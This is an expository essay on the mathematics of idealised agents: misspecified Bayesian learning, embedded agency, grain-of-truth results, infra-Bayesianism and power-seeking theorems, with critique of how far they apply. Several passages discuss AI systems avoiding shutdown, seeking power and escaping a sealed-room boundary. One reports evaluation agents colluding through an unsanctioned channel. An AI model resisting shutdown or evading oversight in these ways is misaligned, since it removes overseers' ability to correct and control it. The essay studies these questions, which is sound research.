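The left side is the learner's total log loss, which is large if the learner gave a low probability to what happened. On every sequence, however long, the learner loses at most ln(1/w) more than P would have. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the hypotheses to experts. The learner trusts an expert more whenever that expert predicts better than the learner does, so it ends up copying a consistently better expert before its extra losses exceed ln(1/w).

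This bound holds even if P is false. If P is true, the learner's probabilities must also approach the true ones. When each observation has two possible outcomes, the expected sum of the squared errors in its probabilities is at most ½ ln(1/w). If there are a thousand equally likely hypotheses and one is true, this limit is about 3.45. On average, the learner's probability is then off by 0.1 or more on at most about 345 observations, however long it runs. A million hypotheses would only double that number, so adding false hypotheses does little harm as long as the true one is included.

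The bound covers only predictions about actions the agent takes. A robot that never presses a button can be wrong forever about what the button does without making a bad prediction about any action it takes, so guarantees about reward also need assumptions about exploration and traps.

### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, with equal prior probability: that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time, or 1/3 of the time. Every head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and every tail halves them, so the odds are 2 to the power of the surplus of heads over tails. After n flips, this surplus is typically about √n in either direction. A surplus of 100 after 10,000 flips (5,050 heads and 4,950 tails) is not unusual, but it gives odds of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ to 1, in favor of a false hypothesis.

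More flips don't help. The surplus keeps returning to zero, so the favored hypothesis keeps changing, but the learner is nearly certain most of the time. The chance that the odds favor one hypothesis by more than 1,000 to 1 is about 93% after 10,000 flips and above 99% after a million. The learner would have done better to keep its first prediction, which averaged the two hypotheses and gave heads a probability of exactly ½.

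These errors can be expensive. Suppose someone keeps offering the learner a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the next flip lands on the side the learner favors. A learner that is nearly certain of one hypothesis values the ticket at about 67 cents, but the ticket is worth 50. Over 10,000 flips, the learner loses more than $900 on average.

The bound on log loss still holds, but it only compares the learner with its own hypotheses. In the run with 5,050 heads, the better hypothesis has a total loss about 554 higher than a fair-coin hypothesis would have, and the learner's loss is slightly higher than that. If the learner had given the fair coin a prior probability of one in a million, its loss would have been at most 13.8 higher than that of the fair-coin hypothesis.

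*Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (Shalizi, 2009) gives a similar example with measurements instead of coin flips. The data come from an equal mixture of two bell curves centered at −1 and +1, but the learner believes they all come from one curve or the other. The learner's estimate of the mean jumps back and forth between −1 and +1, although the average of the data approaches zero. Shalizi adds that a sensible statistician would compare the fitted model with the data and see that something was wrong. In the coin example, the 2/3 hypothesis predicts about 6,667 heads, and 5,050 is 34 standard deviations below that. But Shalizi points out that this check isn't part of formal Bayesian inference. A theorem about a purely Bayesian agent therefore can't assume that the agent makes it.

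The favorite keeps changing because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If they were 0.6 and 1/3, the learner would settle on 0.6, which is false but closer. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, calls this kind of case much more benign. He also discusses a learner that considers every possible bias and asks only whether the coin favors heads or tails. Its estimate of the chance of heads approaches ½. But its probability that the coin favors heads never settles, and in the long run is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. So the learner can predict the flips well and still have a one-in-ten chance of being over 90% sure that a fair coin favors heads.

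### Changing the update rule

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduces the influence of the prior but generally doesn't cure misspecification. Under suitable conditions, the learner's probability concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, measured by average log loss. The learner can still be wrong about how uncertain it should be. In another of Shalizi's examples, the learner becomes certain that the variance of the data is 1, although it is actually 2.

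One repair is to make the learner respond less strongly to evidence by raising each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 0.01, a surplus of 100 heads gives odds of 2 to 1 instead of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. But a fixed learning rate only delays the problem in the coin example. After 100 million flips, the typical surplus is 10,000 and the odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 again. If one of the hypotheses had been true, the learner would also have needed about 100 times as much data to identify it.

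Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that a Bayesian learner can fail to settle on even the best available hypothesis. Their learner fits a curve to points (x, y). For about half of the points, x is random and y is noise around zero. The others lie exactly at (0, 0). The learner's hypotheses include the best curve, y = 0 everywhere, but they all wrongly assume that the noise is equally large at every x. As the data accumulate, the learner puts most of its probability on increasingly complicated curves that predict badly. It performed very well when the researchers removed the points at (0, 0). A learner that chose its own learning rate, about 0.4 in one case, also performed very well.

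This is consistent with the bound on log loss. The learner's average over many complicated curves has lower log loss than any single hypothesis, even though its squared error is poor. Whether dropping the realizability assumption matters therefore depends on which kind of error a theorem is about. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur with real data.

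### When a small error of fit becomes a large one

If the best hypothesis is only nearly true, its small error usually stays small in ordinary prediction, where someone else chooses the cases. The error can grow when the learner has to find the best action, because the actions that look best may be the ones the hypothesis gets wrong.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that this can make learning extremely slow. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out the trade-off in a simpler setting. A learner has a huge number of actions, each with a fixed reward and a description consisting of d numbers. Some linear function of the description predicts every reward to within ε. If ε were 0, the learner could try d suitable actions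 and calculate all the other rewards exactly. With ε above 0, it can try about 4d ln(ln d) + 16 actions and find one whose reward is within about

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and d is 1,000. The learner needs fewer than 8,000 trials, but its action may be 0.91 worse than the best, so the guarantee is almost worthless. If it insists on coming within 0.02 of the best, there are descriptions for which it needs at least

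½ exp[((d − 1)/8) × (ε/0.02)²]

trials on average in the worst case, which is about 18 trillion.

A space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. The proof gives each action one of these directions as its description. One action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. A linear function aligned with the rewarding action's direction predicts 1 for that action and nearly 0 for all the others, so it fits every reward to within ε. But such a function exists whichever action has reward 1, so the descriptions don't help the learner find that action. The learner has to try about half of the actions on average.

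Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that the features in this example are uninformative and that learning is efficient if the fit is accurate enough. This is a good reason not to expect the worst case in every application. Du and colleagues argue that their result is broadly relevant because almost any choice of features admits some hard problem of this kind. The two claims are compatible, since the problems people want to solve may not be the hard ones.

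Agents that act over many steps can have the same difficulty. Du and colleagues show that if linear functions predict the value of every policy with an error on the order of √(H/d), where H is the number of steps in a run, an agent may need a number of runs that is exponential in H. This is true even if it knows exactly where each action leads and only has to learn the rewards. Lattimore and colleagues prove that an agent with a simulator that it can start in any state can learn efficiently if it accepts a larger error, on the order of

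ε√d/(1 − γ)².

If we ignore constants, this equals 1 when ε = 0.001, d = 100 and γ = 0.9, which is a thousand times the original error. So realizability passes the stability test for average prediction error but can fail it for choosing actions.

Du and colleagues' proof also contains a true WLOG step. They assume that every run starts in the same state. In a footnote, they explain that random starts can be handled by adding a new first state from which every action leads to the random starting state. This makes runs one step longer, which hardly affects a result about exponential growth.

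### An agent inside its world

Realizability is more likely to hold if an agent considers more environments. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a prior that covers every environment a computer could simulate and favors those with short programs. If the true environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, its prior probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. When each observation is a single bit, the total squared error in AIXI's predictions is then at most about 347 on average. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, AIXI also predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor even if the world is not computable. But the existing theorems about how well its actions turn out assume realizability.

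AIXI is uncomputable, because calculating its probabilities exactly would require knowing which programs ever produce an output. It is therefore not part of any environment it considers, and nobody can build it.

No computable learner can have such a broad prior. Suppose a computable learner predicts a sequence of bits, and consider an environment that runs the learner's program and always produces the bit the learner considers less likely. This environment is computable too. The learner gives the environment's first t bits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But if the environment had prior probability w, the learner would have to give those bits a probability of at least w. That is impossible once 2⁻ᵗ is smaller than w, so w must be 0.

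An environment like this could arise whenever something in the world responds to the agent's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who has to map a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and make sure it turns out wrong.

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than its environment and made of the same kind of parts, and there may be no clear boundary between the two. A robot can't store the exact state of a building full of computers like its own, and an exact model would also have to include the robot's own memory, which contains the model. The laws that govern the building can be short, and the robot may know them. But Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to the next observation, and the robot may be unable to compute that from the laws in time.

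An embedded agent may also have trouble comparing its actions. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it looks for proofs about what it would get in each case. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true in formal logic because the condition is false. Löb's theorem states that if we can prove that a claim is true if it is provable, then we can prove the claim. Demski and Garrabrant use the theorem to show that one simple agent of this type, given enough time, will prove that the $10 bill is worthless and take the $5. An agent outside its world avoids this problem because its action is an input that it can vary while everything else stays the same.

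### Agents that model each other

Assuming realizability can lead to a contradiction when several learners share a world. Suppose that Ann and Bob each show a coin in every round. Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Both are Bayesian, never randomise, and try to win the current round. Ann's prior gives Bob's actual strategy a probability of one in a thousand, and Bob's prior gives Ann's actual strategy the same probability.

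Whenever Ann mispredicts Bob's move, she has given the true move a probability of at most ½. Ten such mistakes would bring her probability for his moves so far to 1/1,024 or less, but her prior keeps it at 1/1,000 or more. She can therefore lose at most nine rounds, and the same is true of Bob. One of them loses every round, so a game of more than 18 rounds leads to a contradiction. However small a positive probability each gives to the other's real strategy, a long enough game leads to the same contradiction. This is another failure of joint compatibility, because we can assume that both players are deterministic or that both have the other's strategy among their hypotheses, but we can't assume both.

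Game theorists call the search for priors that avoid such contradictions the grain of truth problem, after work by Kalai and Lehrer in 1993. The aim is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of Bayesian players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that class. Small classes of this kind exist, such as one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. This class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round T or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Against such an opponent, a player only has to decide when to defect first, so the best response has the same form. However, the class excludes every strategy that resumes cooperation after the other player defects.

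In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and, for every reasonable prior over the class, a best response to it. They use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that use the oracle themselves. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers "yes" half the time, which makes the two outputs equally likely. This answer is consistent because the oracle is allowed to randomise exactly when the outputs are equally likely. Ann and Bob could use such an oracle to model each other, because it can make their choices random where any definite prediction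 would contradict itself.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players from this class who know the rules of a repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. If the players don't know the rules, the theorem instead covers players who use Thompson sampling, picking hypotheses at random as Kosoy's delegating agent does. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. For example, two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium.

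The strategies in this solution are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations but can't compute how close the latest one is. The players also share the same oracle. The theorem therefore establishes that mutually consistent beliefs are possible for a rich class of agents, but it doesn't give a real program a way to find them within a time limit. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power.

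### Hypotheses that leave something open

Another repair is to use hypotheses that describe the world only partially. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected value over the set. It doesn't need an exact model of the world, as long as at least one of its hypotheses contains the truth.

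Suppose the hypothesis is only that the chance of heads on each flip is between 1/3 and 2/3, and may change from flip to flip. A fair coin now fits the hypothesis. In the worst case, a ticket that pays $1 on heads has an expected value of about 33 cents, so the learner refuses to pay 60 cents for it and avoids the earlier learner's losses. But it also refuses to pay 40 cents, even though the ticket's expected value is 50 cents if the coin is fair.

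A hypothesis can also describe only part of the world. For instance, one hypothesis might be that every second flip lands heads, with no restriction on the others. An agent that trusts this hypothesis can bet on every second flip and ignore the rest, even if an adversary controls them. This is attractive for an embedded agent because it can describe the regularities it understands without modeling everything around them.

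If the agent updates by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, it may later reject a plan it was right to choose at the start, because the worst case can change as evidence comes in. Kosoy and Appel's rule also tracks the value the plan would have had if the evidence had been different, so the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

Using sets of environments as hypotheses weakens the guarantee. The agent learns to do about as well as the best policy for the worst case in the true set, which may be far worse than the best policy for the actual environment. Larger sets are more likely to contain the truth but guarantee less. A set that allows every environment is certain to contain the truth but gives the agent little reason to prefer one action to another. The guarantee also still depends on at least one of the sets being correct. If the coin in the first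 example lands heads 90% of the time, it is outside the set, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Sealed rooms and separate runs

An agent that stands outside its world interacts with that world only through the inputs and outputs in the model. Safety arguments often rely on a stronger boundary, in which nothing the agent does in one run can affect anything outside that run. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe what they believe is the first algorithm for a generally intelligent system that eventually does not seek arbitrary power.

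The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the current episode, and the agent tries to maximise only the reward from that episode. It may persuade the operator to do something after he or she leaves, but by then the agent can't gain any more reward in that episode. So if the room is really sealed and the agent understands this, power over the outside world is of no use to it. The agent does carry what it learns in one episode into the next.

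But the agent has to learn how its rewards arise, and two models may fit all its experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator types, and in the other it is the number the computer's memory will contain a year later. These numbers have always been the same, but an agent that believed the second model would have a reason to influence events outside the room to change the record.

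To rule out such models, the prior penalises hypotheses that need more memory to simulate an episode. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and that any accurate model in which outside events matter to the agent needs more memory than the true one. If the penalty is heavy enough, the agent will then very probably settle on a model that gives it no reason to seek power outside.

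The assumption about memory is plausible, since simulating a room should take less memory than simulating the room and its surroundings. But it covers every possible program, including ones nobody has thought of. Tests of the agent's past predictions can't confirm it, because the dangerous models make the same predictions as the true one. The argument also depends heavily on the seal. If the agent can get a larger reward by sending a message out before the door opens, it has a reason to do so, however small the gain. The theorem concerns what the agent tries to achieve, so it doesn't rule out the operator acting on harmful advice.

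Assuming that runs are independent also affects how we interpret tests. Suppose that each of 1,000 runs has a 0.1% chance of discovering a way to cheat. If the runs are isolated, one of them cheats on average. If they can share discoveries, there is a 63% chance that at least one run finds the trick, and then all the others can use it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated evaluation runs had communicated through an unsanctioned channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

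## Arguing by symmetry over all possible goals

Theorists often want to predict what an agent will do before anyone knows its goal. One method is to consider every possible goal and relabel the outcomes. Swapping two outcomes turns a goal that favors one into a goal that favors the other. The theorems on power-seeking use this method. It resembles the proof that swapped x and y, but its conclusion is about most goals, not all of them.

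### Four rankings out of six

Suppose a robot must choose between A, which switches it off (outcome 1), and B, which keeps it running so it can deliver a parcel to the east wing (outcome 2) or the west wing (outcome 3). The robot ranks the outcomes without ties and picks the option that leads to its favorite. Of the six possible rankings, two favor A (1-2-3 and 1-3-2) and four favor B (2-1-3, 2-3-1, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1).

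We can reach the same result without listing all six rankings. Swapping labels 1 and 2 turns any ranking that favors A into one that favors B, and so does swapping 1 and 3. The first swap turns 1-2-3 into 2-1-3 and 1-3-2 into 2-3-1, while the second turns them into 3-2-1 and 3-1-2. These four new rankings are all different, so at least twice as many rankings favor B as favor A. Turner and Tadepalli use this count for the video game Pac-Man, where outcome 1 is immediate death and the other two are eating a cherry and an apple.

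Unlike the formula for max(x, y), the claim that B is the better choice can change when we swap labels. It is true for the goal 2-1-3 and false for 1-2-3. Relabelling preserves only the number of a goal's relabelled copies that make the claim true. We can therefore start from any goal without loss of generality and find that its copies split four to two, but this doesn't tell us which copy a particular robot has.

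### Optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) applied this argument to finite MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose published version is the 2021 paper behind the claims about shutdown. They assume that the agent sees the full state, its reward depends only on the state, and its policy is optimal. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. A choice is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favor it as favor the alternative.

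The environment also needs a symmetry, in which the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of those that follow the other. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the options are the patterns of states it can settle into. Suppose the corridor robot's motors never slip, and it can stop in any of the five cells or switch itself off for good. There are 720 ways to assign six different rewards to these six final states. "Off" has the highest reward in 120 of them, and one of the cells does in the other 600. Turner and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favour staying on, but Turner and Tadepalli's later version gives the full ratio of five to one.

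This count depends on how we describe the states. If the description also records the cell in which the robot switched off, there are five final states with the robot on and five with it off, so half of the assignments lead to shutdown. The theorem still holds, because it concerns any single final state, and each one is best in only a tenth of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state s by averaging the best achievable value over a distribution of reward functions R:

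POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power ½. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has power ⅔, the expected value of the larger of the two rewards.

An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Suppose the robot can stay in any cell or move right, but never left. Cell 1 has the most power, because the robot can reach all five cells from there. But if only the long run matters, staying in cell 1 is best for just one assignment in five. Otherwise the robot should move right to a better cell, even though it gives up options by doing so. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal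 with probability ⅓ and the alternative with probability ⅔.

Randomness can remove the symmetry. Suppose the robot, if it stays on, drifts uncontrollably between states 2 and 3, spending half its time in each. Switching off puts it in state 1 forever. If the three rewards are 10, 4 and 0, staying on is better in four of the six assignments. If they are 10, 6 and 0, switching off is better in four of the six. Relabelling the states can't turn "always in state 1" into "half the time in each of two states", so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy.

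### Decision rules that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function or the reward function that developers use in training. Let A and B now be sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B in n ways if every parameter setting that makes A more likely than B has n relabelled copies that make B more likely than A. The copies must be allowed settings, and no copy may count twice. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. The proof is the same as for the six rankings, where n was 2.

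The theorem can therefore apply to an agent that is far from optimal. A rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random favors B under every setting. A rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only when the number is 1 favors B at the other five settings. But the theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always chooses A, because that rule is not retargetable.

Retargetability is a weaker assumption than optimality, but it is hard to establish for trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. An early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards cannot redirect it to another. A better explorer might be able to get either a key in the first room or a sword in a later one. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values sends it to the sword.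 Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve. This is plausible, since a method that can produce only one behavior isn't very useful, but their argument is informal.

The prediction also depends on what the parameter applies to. Suppose the player has five possible moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rule assigns a value to each move and picks the highest, four out of five relabellings lead to death. If it assigns values to final outcomes, most relabellings lead down the ladder, because most outcomes require the player to survive. Both rules are retargetable, but they support opposite predictions about survival. We therefore need to know whether training shapes a real system's preferences over actions or over outcomes before we can use the theorem to predict its behavior.

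### From most goals to the goals that training produces

Counting gives every relabelled goal the same weight, but training doesn't, because developers choose the tasks, rewards and examples. The table gives the original count and two invented sets of weights, one for a robot trained to accept shutdown and one for a robot trained only to complete deliveries.

| Ranking | Choice | Equal weights | Trained to accept shutdown | Trained only to deliver |
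|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | A | 1/6 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 1-3-2 | A | 1/6 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 2-1-3 | B | 1/6 | 0.025 | 0.245 |
| 2-3-1 | B | 1/6 | 0.025 | 0.245 |
| 3-1-2 | B | 1/6 | 0.025 | 0.245 |
| 3-2-1 | B | 1/6 | 0.025 | 0.245 |
| **Total for B** | | **0.67** | **0.10** | **0.98** |

Four of the six rankings favor B in every column, but the probability that the robot chooses B ranges from 10% to 98%. Counting rankings can therefore underestimate or exaggerate the danger.

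B remains the more likely choice as long as the rankings that put outcome 1 first have a total weight below ½, so the conclusion still holds if the weights are moderately unequal. Having a million outcomes would not make it much more reliable, even though shutdown would then be best for only one relabelled goal in a million. Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one item from a million, and training can easily provide more information than that. A large majority in the count of goals is therefore weak evidence about a system that developers have trained for a purpose.

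Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find the members that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how to weight the members, and the theorem provides no evidence for it. They also point out that their results apply when we know exactly which reward function the agent optimises. This is correct, but the result is still about that function's relabelled copies. If the actual reward is for a parcel that reaches the east wing, one copy rewards a parcel left on the stairs. Most of the copies could favour staying on even if the actual reward doesn't.

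A trained system also may not pursue what its reward function rewards. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that it will try to obtain reward in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this caveat. It describes power-seeking as proven for optimal policies and measured in small simulated worlds, but leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss. Turner later called these irrelevant counting arguments, and he is right if the aim is to predict a trained system's goals from the count alone.

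### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He assumes that how much she values one possible world is independent of how much she values any other, and that high and low values are equally likely. From these assumptions he proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

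This is consistent with the power-seeking theorems because it compares individual plans, while they compare groups of plans. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes, she has five plans. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. But four of the five begin with waiting, so if all five are equally likely to be best, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. Gallow accepts that instrumental rationality favors choices that allow more choices later. He also finds a tendency to preserve one's current desires and, under a stronger assumption about the distribution, a tendency to leave less to chance. In an online discussion, a commenter objected that most random utility functions would make it valuable to gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident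 about what an agent with random desires would do in that decision.

Keeping more choices open can also put an agent in danger. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. If there are at most five rounds, she has six plans, because she can stop before any of the five or play them all. Five of the six plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if all the plans are equally likely, the tendency to keep choices open leads her to risk her life.

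Gallow also separates the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad applies the same distinction to a widely quoted argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably seek them. In his later critique, Thorstad adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one.

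Even a modest penalty for choosing B can reverse the result of the count. Suppose the robot's utilities for the three outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With no penalty, it chooses B with probability 2/3. If choosing B reduces its utility by 0.2, because it has to resist someone trying to switch it off, the probability falls to about 47%, and with a penalty of 0.5 it falls to about 21%.

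### When more power is attractive to every agent

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption, and their utility functions are random. Relabelling outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. He also restricts utilities to the range from 0 to 1 "without loss of generality". This restriction does preserve generality, because there are finitely many outcomes and rescaling the utilities of final outcomes doesn't change any choice.

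In Tarsney's framework, a position gives an agent power by making lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers everything another offers and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the available lotteries in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get there. But Tarsney notes that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

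Relabelling doesn't always help with those choices. In another of his examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Going down lets the agent choose between the lotteries (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down offers a relabelled copy of that lottery and an extra one. Yet a random agent is equally likely to go either way. Outcome 3 always has probability ⅙, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1.

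Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for only one outcome and 0 for the others, gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. A distribution over either kind of goal can be symmetric among the outcomes, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which position is more attractive.

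The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney's results are therefore more informative about a system with a realistic chance of dominating the world than about one that competes with many others. But power in his sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order. Tarsney states that he isn't arguing that real AI systems will have random goals.

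### A conditional claim about flexible systems

If a decision rule can be set to pursue many different outcomes, and most of those outcomes require the system to keep running, then most settings will lead it to keep running. This holds whether or not real goals are random. An ordinary goal can therefore be enough to make a machine avoid shutdown, which answers the objection that someone would have to give it a survival instinct.

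For systems that take instructions from users, we can also count real tasks instead of possible goals, which avoids the need for a symmetry argument. Suppose users assign 1,000 tasks, and 950 of them would remain unfinished if the system were switched off. A system that cared only about finishing its current task would have a reason to avoid shutdown in those 950 cases.

The condition also suggests that designers could try to prevent a system's response to a shutdown command from changing when they give it a different task. A robot that delivers parcels wherever people ask and switches off whenever they tell it to is retargetable among deliveries but not from shutdown to continued operation. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that this robot will resist shutdown under most of its settings, however many destinations it can serve.

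## Judging whether a proved result applies to a real system

Someone has to examine a particular delivery robot to establish whether it is flexible in the relevant way, because a theorem about flexible decision rules can't establish this. Every other assumption that remains after the reductions also has to be checked against the real system. For example, mirroring the corridor extends a result to chargers at either end, but not to a robot that can fall down the stairs.

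### When a false assumption does no harm

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. For example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming he solves the equations of motion, although he doesn't. Similarly, the formula for the distance an object falls in a vacuum, ½gt², works well for a metal ball dropped from a roof, despite the air. It fails for a feather, so Friedman added that a theory should come with an account of where it works.

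We can treat a utility function as an assumption of this kind. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted rankings accurately predicted language models' choices, but did not accurately predict how well the models worked for each outcome. By Friedman's standard, the assumption is good for predicting choices and poor for predicting performance, whether or not the models really have utility functions.

His defence depends on predictions that someone can check. Many theorems about agents concern systems that don't exist yet, or mistakes that nobody can undo. When we can't test the conclusion in time, it matters much more whether the assumptions are true.

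Friedman had claimed that important theories tend to have very unrealistic assumptions. The philosopher Alan Musgrave replied in 1981 that scientists use "assume" for three kinds of claim. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption limits the theory to cases where the factor is absent. A heuristic assumption leaves out a factor that does matter, as a first step toward a theory that includes it. Newton, for example, could begin with the sun and a single planet and add the pull of the other planets later. Musgrave's distinction shows why Friedman's claim can't be right for domain assumptions, since a theory limited to conditions that never occur applies to nothing.

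Theorems about agents contain all three. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment's transition probabilities never change, but real motors wear out. If the corridor robot's motors decline from working 90% of the time to 89%, the value of always pushing right from cell 3 falls from 7.92 but stays at or above 7.90. That wear is negligible for a theorem about value, but not for an observer who wants to know the slip rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

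The theorem applies only if the environment is communicating. If a robot might fall into an inescapable pit, the theorem gives no bound, not even a weaker one, so anyone who wants to apply it has to check for pits.

The assumption that the agent never randomises was heuristic, and Cifuentes later proved the result without it, though with a weaker bound. Until someone removes a heuristic assumption in this way, a reader should take the result to cover only systems that satisfy the assumption.

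An effect that is negligible in one case can also change the result in another. Theorists sometimes model the training of an AI system as a continuous process, although a computer trains it in separate steps. Suppose training tries to minimise ½kx² by changing a single number x, and each step subtracts η times the slope, kx. Each step then multiplies x by 1 − ηk. In the continuous model, x shrinks toward zero for any positive k. With η = 0.1 and k = 1, the real process multiplies x by 0.9 at each step, so x also shrinks toward zero. With k = 30, it multiplies x by −2, so the size of x grows without limit, even though a proof that x shrinks would be correct for the continuous model.

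Musgrave's division leaves out one harmless kind of assumption. For example, Nayebi's lower bounds on communication assume agents with unlimited computing power. No real agent has this, and the assumption may have a large effect, but nobody needs to relax it later because the bounds also hold for weaker agents. So we still need the test of direction, one of the five tests for a reduction, to judge an assumption that no reduction removes.

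### Changing the assumptions

Robustness analysis is a way to check whether a conclusion still holds when the assumptions change. The biologist Richard Levins proposed it in 1966 for models of populations, all of which simplify nature in some way. If several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

The world-model theorem does fairly well by this standard, given its later extensions and the experiment with agents that violated its competence assumption. But the versions that recover transition probabilities all require the agent to bet well on how often something will happen, with no penalty for delay. In 1993, the philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins that if all the models are false, their agreement may come from something false they share. So the agreement among these theorems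 is little evidence about an agent with a deadline.

Changing one assumption at a time can also be misleading. The robot with the touch sensor can visit both ends of the corridor if it has either memory or a coin to flip. It still succeeds if we remove only one of these, so we might conclude that neither matters, but a robot with neither fails. Ten assumptions that may each hold or not give 1,024 combinations, far too many to prove one by one, so theorists have to work out from the proof which assumptions can substitute for one another.

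### The dispute over idealised agents

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study what agents are and how they behave. Some of its defenders compare idealised agents to the frictionless surfaces in introductory physics, which students learn about before friction.

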